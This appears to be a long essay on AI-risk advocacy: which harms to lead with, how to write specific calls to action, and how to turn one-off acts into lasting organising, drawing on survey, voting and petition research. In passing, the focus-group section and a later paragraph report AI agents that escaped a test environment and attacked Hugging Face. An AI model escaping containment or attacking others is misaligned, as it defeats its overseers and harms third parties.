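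The comparison is weak because marching takes much more time than sending an email, and one person can send many emails. The march also doesn't seem to have been purely about extinction. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) describes a march on 28 February, apparently the same one, in which a coalition called for binding citizens' assemblies on AI as well as a pause on frontier research. Still, if warning of extinction were a powerful way to get ordinary people to march, someone would probably have drawn a bigger crowd by now.

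### Putting both in the same resource

Critics of AI extinction warnings, many of them researchers who study bias and surveillance, have argued for years that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is doing now. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three preregistered survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial, and then answered questions about their concerns.

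The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks and no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms, which agrees with the other two studies.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern just after people had read some headlines, and a person can be concerned about many things at once. Legislators' time and front-page space are more limited, so extinction could still crowd out other harms there. But the finding means that a single page can open with the risks chatbots pose to children and then mention extinction without making readers care less about the children.

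Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests an order for presenting AI risks. Engagious, an American research firm, held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The script that worked across all four groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then described a very recent incident, moved on to catastrophic risks and finished with specific regulations.

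In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment that July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

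These were focus groups, without a control group or published figures, and the script changed in other ways between rounds. The second version acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction, which may have made people less resistant. Even so, the result casts doubt on the usual choice between near harms and extinction. An AI system breaking out of a test and hacking a company is a present event with a victim and somebody to be angry with, and it is also evidence about loss of control. The American message test and the British trial both took place before the attack. A message about extinction might do better now if it started from the attack, though no one seems to have tested this.

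### Whether a near harm leads people further

For someone worried about extinction, opening with near harms makes sense only if it helps prevent extinction. It could do so if people who act on a near harm later support measures against catastrophe, or if laws passed in response to the near harm also cover catastrophic risks.

The second route is better supported. Engagious found that people favoured six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a way to switch systems off in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centers. Someone who cares only about jobs or children can support most of these. Conservatives accepted them more readily as specific rules than as "more regulation". A resource can therefore ask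 for a specific measure without first convincing readers of the risk of extinction.

A single harm can help to produce a general law, as happened in Britain. After 14-year-old Molly Russell killed herself in 2017, her father campaigned about the material Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act of 2023 went far beyond that kind of material and gave a regulator broad powers over online platforms. But the Act still concerned what people see and do online, and limiting how companies train their most powerful AI systems would be a much bigger step.

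How much it helps to lead with a near-term harm depends on what would fix that harm. The table lists likely remedies for several harms and how each would affect catastrophic risk.

| Harm a resource opens with | Remedy readers are likely to want | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A data center's use of water and power | Refuse permission, or make the company pay for its own supply | Some delay if many places refuse, little if the company builds elsewhere |
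| Job loss | Retraining, income support, limits on layoffs | Little, unless it slows the spending on AI |
| Chatbots that harm teenagers | Age checks, or a ban on romantic chatbots for minors | Little directly, though a new regulator might later get wider powers |
| AI agents that hack companies | Independent testing, incident reports, a way to shut systems down | Direct, if the rules cover the most powerful systems |

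A company could fully address the reader's concern in any of the first three rows and still keep building superintelligence. For example, a data center with its own clean power and recycled water would remove most of the neighbours' objections but would not change the danger from AI.

There is very little evidence for the first route, in which people move from one concern to the next. Some PauseAI campaigners say they tried leading with near-term harms and rejected it. Their account is worth considering because few people have tried both this and leading with extinction. But they believed in the extinction argument from the start and presumably made it with more conviction, so leading with near-term harms might still work for someone else.

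The record of local campaigns partly supports them. In 2021, Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people. Truthout reports that residents, farmers and climate activists objected to its scale, its use of scarce renewable energy and the secrecy of the negotiations. They lost the council vote, but they also lobbied the national government, which owned part of the land, and Truthout counts the outcome among the clearest victories against data centers. The same objections would have applied to an aluminium smelter, so winning such a fight doesn't teach people to worry about what the computers might do.

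Social Change Lab itself made a similar point in Waging Nonviolence (2025), describing fights over specific AI harms as scattered and local, without the connection to larger risks that would make them a movement. One example was Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Social Change Lab credited his case with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, months before the arrest. People tend to remember cause and effect in cases like this as neater than it was, so it makes sense to be careful with precedents on either side of the dispute.

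*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that broad hostility to AI can help even if it never turns into concern about extinction, because companies find it hard to keep promising one thing and doing another. It cites oil companies, including ExxonMobil, which published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of investor pressure. That example supports only a modest version of the claim, since publishing a report on climate risk doesn't itself reduce oil extraction.

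The claim that only near harms can make AI a political priority also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Most of AI's rise up Americans' list of priorities came after August 2026, when agents that had escaped control were in the news. Data centers were in the news too, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An experiment could help settle this by showing some people a message about a near harm and others a message about extinction, then asking everyone a month later to act on a measure against catastrophe. Until someone runs it, funders should treat the idea that concern about near harms leads to concern about catastrophe as unproven.

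### Honest framing

The strategy also faces a moral objection. Trippenbach and his co-authors say openly that campaigners should use topics people already care about, because extinction doesn't engage them. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots might reasonably feel used if she learns that the organisers were mainly concerned about superintelligence and focused on children because that message tested well. Even if everything she read was true, she would have been wrong about why they wrote to her and what they wanted her support for.

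Most people would see nothing wrong with a doctor who tells a vain smoker about wrinkles before mentioning cancer. The doctor believes what she says about wrinkles, the patient can guess her real concern, and quitting fixes both problems. A campaign on AI can fail in each of these respects, so it can't always rely on the usual defence that all persuasion involves selection. A group would fail most clearly if it privately thought data centers use a trivial amount of water but campaigned on water because the environment scored 100.

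To lead with a harm honestly, the writer must believe that it is real and worth preventing for its own sake. The action requested of readers should address that harm, or the page should explain why it doesn't. Readers should also be able to learn the organisation's wider aims before they give their name or email address. A few sentences are enough: "We work on AI because we think it could eventually kill everyone. We also think companion chatbots are hurting children now, and this bill deals only with those." The organisation shouldn't later count people who signed a petition for that bill as supporters of a global AI pause.

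Writers can also exploit the availability heuristic only as far as honesty allows. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm regardless of how common such cases are. A story about one death is a fair illustration, but if readers conclude that thousands of teenagers have died this way, the writer has misinformed them. The writer should give the number of known cases, or admit that nobody has a reliable count.

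A resource that leads with extinction can still mislead readers. It does so if the writer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but writes as though it were certain, or leaves out that many experts disagree.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the focus groups suggest that being open about extinction may do less harm than campaigners fear. If so, the choice of which risk to lead with depends mainly on what the page asks readers to do. A page asking residents to attend a hearing on a data center can begin with the data center. A page asking for an international halt to superintelligence has to make the argument about catastrophe early, because no other argument on the page would justify a halt.

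## Writing the request and making it easy to carry out

An author can spend weeks deciding which risk to open with, then end with a request as vague as "Get involved". Readers who get that far probably agree with at least part of the argument, but they still have to work out what to do, whom to contact and when. Writing a clearer request takes little work, since it is usually a paragraph and a link. The evidence on how to write one comes mostly from voting and climate campaigns, and there is hardly any on some points.

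### One request or several

The usual argument for offering a list of actions is that it lets readers choose one that suits them. One reader may have money to give, while another has a free evening and lives in a district with an upcoming vote.

In the climate megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues, the later an act appeared in a list, the fewer people did it. Participants could do or promise eleven things, shown in random order, from signing up for a newsletter to writing to a representative. When the researchers adjusted for the effect of position, estimated uptake rose by about five percentage points in every group. They suggest that campaigns ask for demanding acts early or ask for fewer things. The participants were paid and had a reason to stay until the end, so the decline is probably steeper on a website.

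Eleven requests still probably produced more acts in total than one would have, but some acts are much more useful than others. Sharing a video is worth much less than writing to a legislator who is about to vote, and a reader who has shared the video may feel they have done enough. A page can avoid this by asking for a postcode and then showing each reader only the most useful act. The rest can go on a separate page for people who want to do more.

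Many campaigners start with a small request, hoping that people who agree to it will find a bigger one harder to refuse. When Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI model to persuade people by building up their commitment, petition signing rose by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for all their strategies together. Starting small seems to gain very little, and if readers tire as the megastudy's participants did, fewer of them will reach the bigger request.

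### Where to put it

There seems to be no good experiment on where in an article or video a request should go. Most authors put it at the end, after the whole argument, but many readers have left by then.

Putting the request near the top suits readers who already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who had. Most of the public already wants AI under control, so many of a page's readers probably arrive as supporters. They don't need forty minutes of argument before learning what they can do. A sentence with a link near the top, followed by the full request at the end, serves both supporters and readers who still need persuading, with almost no downside.

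An early request does show readers at once that the page is meant to get them to act, and people dislike that. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of being contacted by a campaign about an issue they cared about. When the campaign openly aimed to persuade them, people found the contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than when it aimed to inform them, and they trusted the organisation less. In Britain they were also less willing to take part. An author can't honestly avoid this by hiding the request until the last paragraph, because the aim is the same wherever the request appears. It probably helps to keep the explanation fair to people who disagree and to label the request clearly, so that readers can tell the two apart.

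### How specific to be

A specific request names the act, the person to contact, the thing to ask for and the date. Readers then have less to work out, and a legislator who gets the message has a specific request to agree to. Even one practical detail can have a measurable effect. In a get-out-the-vote (GOTV) test, text messages that helped people find their polling place raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points (Gold, Rosmarin and colleagues, *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results*). That is one extra voter for every 500 people, at a cost of $128 per extra voter.

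Specific requests go out of date. A page that asks readers to write about a bill that died in March makes the organisation look inattentive. Videos are harder to correct than pages, but a video can send viewers to a web address that always shows the current request. Someone then has to keep that page up to date, and funders of one-off resources tend to forget this ongoing cost.

A specific request also gives readers something to disagree with. Someone who would support "safer AI" may object to a particular bill. The campaign then loses a nominal supporter, but a message without a specific request was unlikely to affect a vote.

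### Plans for acts that have to wait

A reader can send an email immediately, but she has to wait for office hours to phone and for the scheduled day to attend a hearing. Good intentions often fail during the wait. The best-known remedy is an implementation intention, a plan that fixes when, where and how someone will act. It usually takes the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". For a phone call it might be "When I sit down with my coffee on Thursday morning, I will ring Senator Lopez's office." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan links the act to a cue, which then prompts the act without the person having to decide again.

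Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. An updated analysis in 2024 covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better if they had the if–then form, if people rehearsed them and if people badly wanted the goal.

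These averages are probably too optimistic for a political campaign. The 94 tests covered just over 8,000 people, or fewer than 90 each on average, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find large effects. Elections are a harder test, because researchers can check official records to see who voted.

Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, ran the best-known experiment on voting plans before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary, with 287,228 registered Democrats who seldom voted in primaries. A firm phoned some of them in the last three days before the election. One script reminded people of the election and their duty to vote. A second also asked whether they intended to vote, and a third added questions about what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Most of the sample received no call and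 served as a control group.

The plain reminder did nothing. The planning call raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among the people the callers reached. Since they reached only 23% of those they were supposed to call, the gain across everyone assigned to that script was 0.9 points:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.23} \approx 4$$

If willingness to vote follows a bell curve, 4.1 points is a shift of about 0.10 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the average effect in the 2006 meta-analysis. The estimate is also imprecise. The 0.9 points amount to about 175 extra votes among 19,411 people, and the study couldn't separate the effect of the planning questions from the effect of asking people whether they intended to vote.

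The whole gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points. In larger households the call had no detectable effect. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters have already talked about when they will go, and people living alone were indeed more likely to answer "don't know" to the planning questions. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation only after seeing the data. If it is right, planning prompts should help most with acts that people don't discuss at home, which probably include calling a state senator.

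A later test of an online planning tool is less encouraging. In *2018 Ballotready "make a plan to vote" impact analysis*, Cantoni, Jo and Smith randomly sent 119,211 visitors to a voter information website either to its usual page or to a tool that asked when they would vote and offered reminders. Turnout in the American midterms was 74% in both groups, with estimated gains of 0.03 to 0.13 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Around 70–75% of the people who got the tool used it to some extent, so lack of use explains only a little of this result. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the trial, judged it well conducted in *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Evaluate BallotReady’s Make a Plan to Vote*.

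Most of these visitors would have voted anyway, which left little room to raise turnout. They also filled in a web form, while the Pennsylvanians had to answer a stranger on the phone. A resource about AI risk is much more like the web form.

Text messages from TurboVote, a service that sends election reminders, raised turnout in a primary by 0.36 percentage points, mostly because of a text that prompted people to plan (ideas42, 2019). In an online experiment during Canada's 2015 election, planning questions increased turnout only among people who had also received information on how to vote (Anderson, Loewen and McGregor, 2018, *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*). This makes sense because someone who doesn't know where the polling station is can't plan how to get there.

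Results from online courses are also mixed. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) cites one trial in which writing a concrete study plan raised completion by about 29%, which would take a course's completion rate from 10% to about 13%. It also cites a trial with 18,043 learners in which an invitation to schedule lectures in advance made no difference. People may need to write the plan down, since many will ignore an invitation to make one.

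For a hearing or a phone call, a line that asks readers when they will do it and offers to put it in their calendar is worth adding after the address and opening hours. The likely gain is between a fraction of a percentage point and a few points, and the line takes almost no work to add. For an email that takes two minutes, a planning question is just another step, so the page should ask readers to send it now. Planning was the best single strategy in the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, at 21.2 points, but it beat the next best by less than a point, and participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended.

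### How many steps it takes

Every extra page or box gives readers another chance to stop. In the megastudy, 41% of participants who did no exercise wrote a letter to their representative, but only 19% said they had signed a petition, even though writing a letter is more work. This is probably because they could write the letter within the survey and the researchers delivered it, whereas signing the petition presumably meant leaving the survey. Some of the letters opposed climate action, so the 41% isn't purely a measure of support.

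Tools for writing to lawmakers remove steps in much the same way. The reader types in an address, the software finds the politicians who represent it and offers a message, and the reader sends it, with or without changes. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, has a two-step tool called *Take Action on AI*. It looks up the reader's federal and state representatives, and the reader then sends them a personalised message about AI regulation. In February 2026 PauseAI promoted a tool that drafts an email to a country's AI policymakers in under two minutes.

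ControlAI's tools may be the most heavily used of these. Over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain have sent about five messages each through them. Since an American has three members of Congress and a Briton has one MP, that average suggests that many people wrote more than once, unless the tools also sent messages to other lawmakers. It would be useful to know which, because five messages to one office from the same person are worth far less than messages from five constituents.

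### Ease and identical letters

Tools that make letters very easy to write also tend to make them alike. Staff who see the same paragraph two hundred times learn how many people used the tool, but little about how strongly they feel. Nobody appears to have measured how much less weight an office gives a ready-made letter than an original one, but it is easy to calculate how large the difference would have to be before making letters easier to write became a mistake.

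Imagine that 1,000 people click on a request. With a ready-made letter, 400 of them send it. With an empty box, 150 write something of their own. The empty box is the better design if an original letter counts for more than

$$\frac{400}{150} \approx 2.7$$

times as much as a ready-made one. These numbers are invented, but a maker can find the real ones by trying both versions for a week. What remains unknown is the weight.

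There are hints that an original letter's weight can be well above 2.7. Congressional staff told researchers that fewer than 50 personalised messages could be enough for an office to consider a request, while ControlAI's British subscribers sent some 10,000 emails for every five to ten signatures. The comparison is very rough, since considering a request is much easier than signing a public statement, and some subscribers may have rewritten the text.

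The number of other people writing matters too. Each additional identical letter adds less, and the hundredth adds almost nothing, but an office that gets only three emails on a bill may hardly notice that they are alike. A campaign on a little-known bill in a small state should therefore make writing as easy as possible, while one aimed at Congress has more reason to have people write something themselves.

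Most campaigns can do both to some degree. The tool can supply the facts and the request, and leave the opening for the reader to write. An empty box intimidates people, so it should come with a question they can answer, such as "What do you do for a living, and has AI changed it?" Some people won't send the letter if they have to answer first, but if the question is optional, most will probably skip it. Whether to require an answer again depends on how many letters the office is likely to get.

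### When AI writes the letter

A campaign could have an AI model write a different letter for each person, which would seem to make the letters both easy to send and varied. The best evidence on this comes from Change.org, a petition website that introduced an AI writing tool in 2023. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.5 million petitions. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access to the tool ten weeks before Australia, so the researchers could compare how petitions changed in those countries and in Australia over the same weeks.

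The typical petition grew from about 110 words to 165 and required another year and a half of schooling to read. Titles used verbs like "stop" and "let" less often, and "implement" and "establish" more often. A measure of how similar any two petitions were also rose by 9%. People who rated a sample of the petitions thought the ones from the AI period were better written and more persuasive.

They did no better with the public. The share of petitions that got at least one comment within a month didn't change significantly, and the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 7.7. This is a large drop, because only around three in ten petitions reached ten signatures before the tool. The result covers all petitions written with access to the tool, and the researchers estimate that just over half used it.

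One explanation is that good writing used to be a sign of effort. Someone who took the trouble to write a clear petition would probably also send it to fifty friends. That connection weakened once anyone could produce a clear petition in a minute. Consistent with this, Corpus and colleagues found that writing quality predicted success before the tool arrived, but afterwards predicted it less well or even predicted failure. Legislative staff may also come to see fluent letters as a weaker sign of effort, although a letter only needs to convince one office, while a petition needs to attract strangers.

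Readers may also object to the use of AI itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told some people that the campaign contact would be a chatbot and others that it would be a human campaigner. In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable, more of a threat to their freedom and less beneficial. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and trusted the organisation behind it less. A group that warns people about AI could get a worse reaction because it would also look hypocritical, but the experiment didn't test this.

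People may disapprove of chatbots and still be persuaded by them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations with a chatbot greatly increased petition signing. But those participants were paid to talk to the model, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch only described a chatbot to theirs. A campaign that used a chatbot might win more signatures from the people who talked to it and lose the trust of many who only heard about it. It is safer to use AI to help readers with a letter they have started themselves, and to tell them that AI is helping.

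### What two signing rates can show about ease

Campaigners who argue for easier requests sometimes point to two studies of petitions on AI. About 3% of participants signed in a survey of Americans, Germans and Italians in late 2024, while over 25% reportedly signed in Social Change Lab's British trial in March 2026. The petition link in the first survey was easy to miss, so a better link might explain the difference, but the studies also took place in different countries and more than a year apart.

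The studies differed in too many other ways, though. AI was far more prominent in the news by 2026. The British participants read about eleven kinds of harm, while those in the earlier study read speeches about jobs or nothing at all. The petitions had different demands. The earlier study counted signatures on the petition site. If the British figure includes people who only said they had signed, that could explain part of the gap.

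Signing rates can vary a good deal even when the steps stay the same. In two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people signed through the same kind of separate website, yet the conversations raised signing by about seven percentage points more in the second study, which had new participants and new persuasion strategies. Differences like these are less able to explain a gap of 22 points, so the awkward link in the first survey probably mattered, though we can't say how much.

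The comparison shows that more than 3% of people will sometimes sign a petition about AI, but it isn't evidence that a website could get a quarter of its visitors to sign, because both studies paid people to read to the end. A researcher could measure directly how much ease matters by giving half of one sample the link next to the question and the other half the link on the last page.

### What to tell readers about the effect

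Readers who doubt that their letter matters need a reason to think it might. The megastudy tested 17 exercises, and the ones that did best on each type of act had little in common.

| Exercise | Content | Largest gain over no exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Success and good feelings | Campaigns that had won, and the happiness and friendships people get from taking part | Public advocacy +10 points, political advocacy +6 |
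| Purity | America's natural treasures as sacred places that pollution is spoiling | Financial advocacy +6, and real donations +7 |
| Patriotism | Protecting nature as a way to protect American life | Odds of writing a letter up 27% |
| Correcting misperceptions | What climate change costs households, and which actions help | Promises to fly less or eat less beef +6 |

The first two exercises had similar effects on public, political and financial acts, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. The purity exercise also raised financial advocacy among Republicans by 7 points, while most of the others had little effect on that group. These results are a reason to be cautious about copying the top-scoring exercise, because the best choice depends on whether a campaign needs letters or money and on who is reading. Whether anything about AI works like the purity of a national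 park is an open question, though childhood might.

The success stories are the easiest part to adapt. A request can include an example of a similar campaign that won and what people like the reader did in it. It can also include who else will be at the hearing and their plan to go for a drink afterwards, which is close to the promise made in the winning exercise.

However, information about impact doesn't always work better than other approaches. In one strategy Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the AI model focused on what signing would achieve. This raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, the same narrow range as nearly everything else they tested.

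Claims about what an action will achieve fail most often through exaggeration. When PauseAI asked people to send emails before an AI summit, it told them that every signature and every email makes it harder for decision-makers to ignore citizens' concerns. This may be true, but no reader could check it, and someone who gets no reply may conclude that it was false. A modest claim with a source is safer. If one letter has a very small chance of affecting something very large, the request can include that.

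### After the click

People want to know that their message was sent. Some tools only open a draft in the reader's email program, so the reader has to press "send" again, and a few will close the window thinking they have finished. The page should make clear when the message has been sent, and mention that the office may take weeks to reply, probably with a standard letter.

This is also a good moment for a second request, because people who have just acted are far more willing to act again than visitors to the page in general are to act at all. PauseAI's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) is a typical example. It thanks people for signing a petition about the summit in India, says the summit starts in a few days, and asks them to share the petition and then email their country's policymakers. The deadline and the link to each country's contacts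 make these requests easy to act on.

The order of the requests is more doubtful. Emailing a policymaker takes more effort than sharing a link, and the megastudy suggests asking for the harder act first. Asking people to share first would be better only if sharing brought in enough new people who then sent their own emails. PauseAI could test this by giving half of its signers the requests in the opposite order.

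### Rewriting "get involved"

Suppose that a page about AI accidents ends with "Get involved in the fight for safe AI", and that a state senate is about to consider a relevant bill. For a reader whose senator has a vote, the request could look like this (the bill and the senator are invented):

> Senate Bill 212 would make AI companies report serious accidents to the state. The Commerce Committee votes on it on Thursday 11 March. Your senator, Maria Lopez, is on the committee and hasn't said how she will vote.
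>
> Please email her by Wednesday evening and ask her to vote yes. We have written the request. Add a sentence or two about who you are and why you care. It takes about five minutes, and her office will see your name and address.
>
> In one small experiment in New Hampshire, legislators who received about three emails each from supporters of a bill seemed more likely to vote for it.
>
> Button: Email Senator Lopez

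| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Asks for one thing | People do less of whatever comes later in a list |
| Names the bill and says what it does | The reader can decide whether she agrees, and the senator has something to say yes to |
| Names the senator and her position | The reader doesn't have to look her up, and can see why a message from this district matters |
| Gives the date of the vote and an earlier deadline | Messages probably matter most just before a vote, and a deadline gives the reader a reason to write tonight |
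| Supplies the request but leaves room for a personal sentence | Most of the work is done, and the letters won't all be the same |
| States the time needed and what the office will see | Readers who mind can stop now instead of halfway through the form |
| Cites one experiment and calls it small | The reader gets a reason to think a few emails could count, without a promise that they will |

If the campaign wanted phone calls, the page would also include the office's number and opening hours, the question "When will you call?", and a button that adds the chosen time to the reader's calendar.

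Readers whose senators aren't on the committee should see a different message: "Your senator doesn't have a vote on this bill yet. Leave your email address and we'll write to you if that changes."

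## Turning a first act into lasting involvement

Readers who email Senator Lopez, or who leave an address so the campaign can contact them when their own senator has a vote, end up on its mailing list. The campaign will want more letters for the next bill. It also needs people to book a room before the hearing and phone inactive members, but very few people on such a list ever do that kind of work.

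Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014) studied an extreme case, the Save Darfur Cause on Facebook, which more than a million people joined from 2007 onwards. About one member in 400 donated through it, and nearly three-quarters never recruited anyone. *Online slacktivism* (2014), a blog post discussing the study, reports that appeals by post typically get money from 2% to 8% of recipients. It also notes how quickly members' activity fell. These findings don't prove that joining made people less willing to help, because joining took one click and many members would probably never have given anything.

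### Whether a small act leads to a larger one

Psychologists expect a small act to have two opposite effects. People like to be consistent, so someone who has signed a petition may feel she ought to keep helping. She may also feel she has done her share, an effect called moral licensing.

The classic evidence for consistency comes from Freedman and Fraser (1966), who asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments of this kind found much smaller gains on average.

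Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) studied small acts that lead to no further involvement, which they called token support. Shortly before Remembrance Day in Canada, they gave some people a poppy to wear, others a poppy in an envelope, and a third group nothing. Soon afterward, someone asked all three groups to donate to veterans. The people with a poppy in an envelope gave the most. Those wearing one did not give significantly more than people who had received nothing. Their explanation is that a public gesture already satisfies the wish to look good to others, which leaves less reason to do anything else. The difference between public and private support disappeared when people first thought about how the cause matched their own values.

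Wearing the poppy failed to increase donations but didn't reduce them below those of the third group, although critics of online petitions often cite this paper as proof that easy acts do harm. In Schumann and Klein's (2015) experiments, however, people who had done something easy online for a group became less willing to attend a discussion or a demonstration, apparently because they thought they had already made a real contribution. Lee and Hsieh (2013) found instead that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity, though keen people may simply do both. In another experiment, people who could tick a box to support UNICEF later wrote fewer slogans for it but were just as likely to buy its chocolate.

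Most of these experiments were small, and moral licensing itself is in some doubt. When Kuper and Bott (2019) adjusted for studies that were probably never published, the average effect became much smaller. A first act seems more likely to lead to another when people do it for their own reasons and the next request concerns the same cause, and less likely when they do it to be seen or are told it achieved a great deal. A campaign that thanks every signer for "making history" may therefore lead them to feel they have done enough. Asking readers to add a sentence about why they care, as in the email to Senator Lopez, is similar to the values exercise that made public support more likely to lead to further action.

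### Mobilising and organising

The political scientist Hahrie Han, who has studied why some civic groups keep people involved much better than others, distinguishes mobilising from organising. The Commons Social Change Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary of her 2014 book of the same name, quotes her definition of mobilising as "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action". A group that mobilises sends an email alert, counts the replies and sends another, while one that organises builds relationships with some of those people and teaches them to recruit and lead others. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that, according to Han, many groups fall into one of these patterns without choosing it.

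Han studied local chapters of two national associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. She used observation, surveys and field experiments to compare chapters with strong and weak records of getting people involved. The strong chapters used mass communication to find as many interested people as possible, then spent a lot of time on a few of them. Han argues that this made a difference beyond the advantages of place. She disagrees with observers who think activism depends on living in San Francisco instead of Montgomery, Alabama, or on personal advantages such as education, income or a politically involved family.

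A simple model shows why recruiting matters so much to a group that wants to last. If a share *s* of active members are still active a year later, and each member recruits *r* new active members on average, then

$$N_{\text{next year}} = N_{\text{this year}} \times (s + r)$$

As an invented example, suppose a group of 100 keeps half its members each year. If each member recruits an average of 0.4 people a year, the group shrinks to 59 in five years. If each recruits 0.6, it grows to 161. If members recruit nobody, only about three are left, and the group has to keep buying advertisements to replace the rest.

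Han's comparison has a weakness, because a chapter full of keen members finds it easier to organise, so its organising may be partly a result of involvement. Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010), in *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*, tried to separate cause from effect by surveying local Sierra Club groups and their leaders across the United States. They found that money and a favourable area helped, but what leaders and active members did inside the group mattered too. One of their explanations was that successful groups had more committed activists, but this doesn't explain how those people became committed.

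In three experiments with civic associations, Han (2016) found that people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the association treated them as people it had a relationship with, instead of only sending them requests.

### Being asked by a person

Organising relies on personal contact, and the best trials of personal contact come from elections. Gerber and Green (2000) randomly assigned nearly 30,000 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive visits, letters, phone calls, some combination of these, or nothing. Doorstep conversations raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Each letter added about half a point, and the calls had no detectable effect. In later trials, canvassing raised turnout by roughly 2.5 points on average, still well above the effect of ordinary mail.

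A stranger can ask someone to vote, which takes an hour, but friends seem to matter more for anything more demanding. Doug McAdam (1986) compared people who had applied to spend the summer of 1964 registering Black voters in Mississippi, where they could expect violence. About three-quarters went and the rest withdrew. The two groups had similar political views, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before and had closer ties to other volunteers. The study is especially useful here because everyone in it was already convinced and had applied to go.

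Part of the advantage of personal contact may come from conversation itself, since the chatbot in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also raised petition signing. But signing a petition takes a minute, and there seems to be no evidence that a chatbot can get someone to come to meetings for a year. A website could probably add personal contact most easily by asking new signers whether a nearby volunteer may phone them.

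### Courses, career advice and directories

BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, runs online AI safety courses in which people do the reading and then discuss it in small groups. Its figures for how many participants later work in the field are unusually high. According to BlueDot's review of its 2022 course on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), 5% of participants had been working on AI safety beforehand and 37% were later.

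The rise of 32 points almost certainly overstates the course's effect. An effect that large would be extraordinary for an informational resource, and people apply for such a course because they are already thinking of working in the field. The organisers also choose whom to admit. If a quarter of the students would have found such work without the course, then the course accounts for 12 of the 37 points. The field was also hiring much more after 2022, which would have helped even the applicants BlueDot turned away. And a course can report excellent results for its graduates after most of its students have dropped out, so a funder needs to know what share of those who started are counted.

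Discussion groups should help people finish a course, because somebody notices when they don't turn up. If former students lead later groups, such a course also comes close to what Han means by organising. But such courses are selective, and they train people more for jobs than for public campaigns.

80,000 Hours measures plan changes. It says that more than 3,000 people have told it they significantly changed their career plans because of its advice. That total includes only people who reported back, and some of them may not have changed jobs yet. It also covers many causes besides AI and goes back to 2011. 80,000 Hours has had millions of readers in that time, so the conversion rate is tiny. The low rate is only weak evidence against the advice, because one researcher who would otherwise have gone into advertising could do as much good as a great many readers who just enjoyed the article.

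AISafety.com is a directory of courses, communities, jobs, funders and projects looking for volunteers. It helps people who are keen but know nobody in the field. Because readers leave the site through a link, the people who run it can count clicks more easily than they can find out who was still volunteering six months later. The projects' organizers know who stayed and could share that information.

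All three suit people who have already decided that AI risk matters enough to spend months on it. PauseAI's local groups are open to anyone who can spare a Saturday, and protest attendance is the best public record of their progress.

### A march in London and a council meeting in New Brunswick

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports an estimate of 300 people at the peak of the London march on 28 February 2026. The organisers counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, the new group behind the call for citizens' assemblies, so the 300 included people who had come about jobs, art or democracy. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

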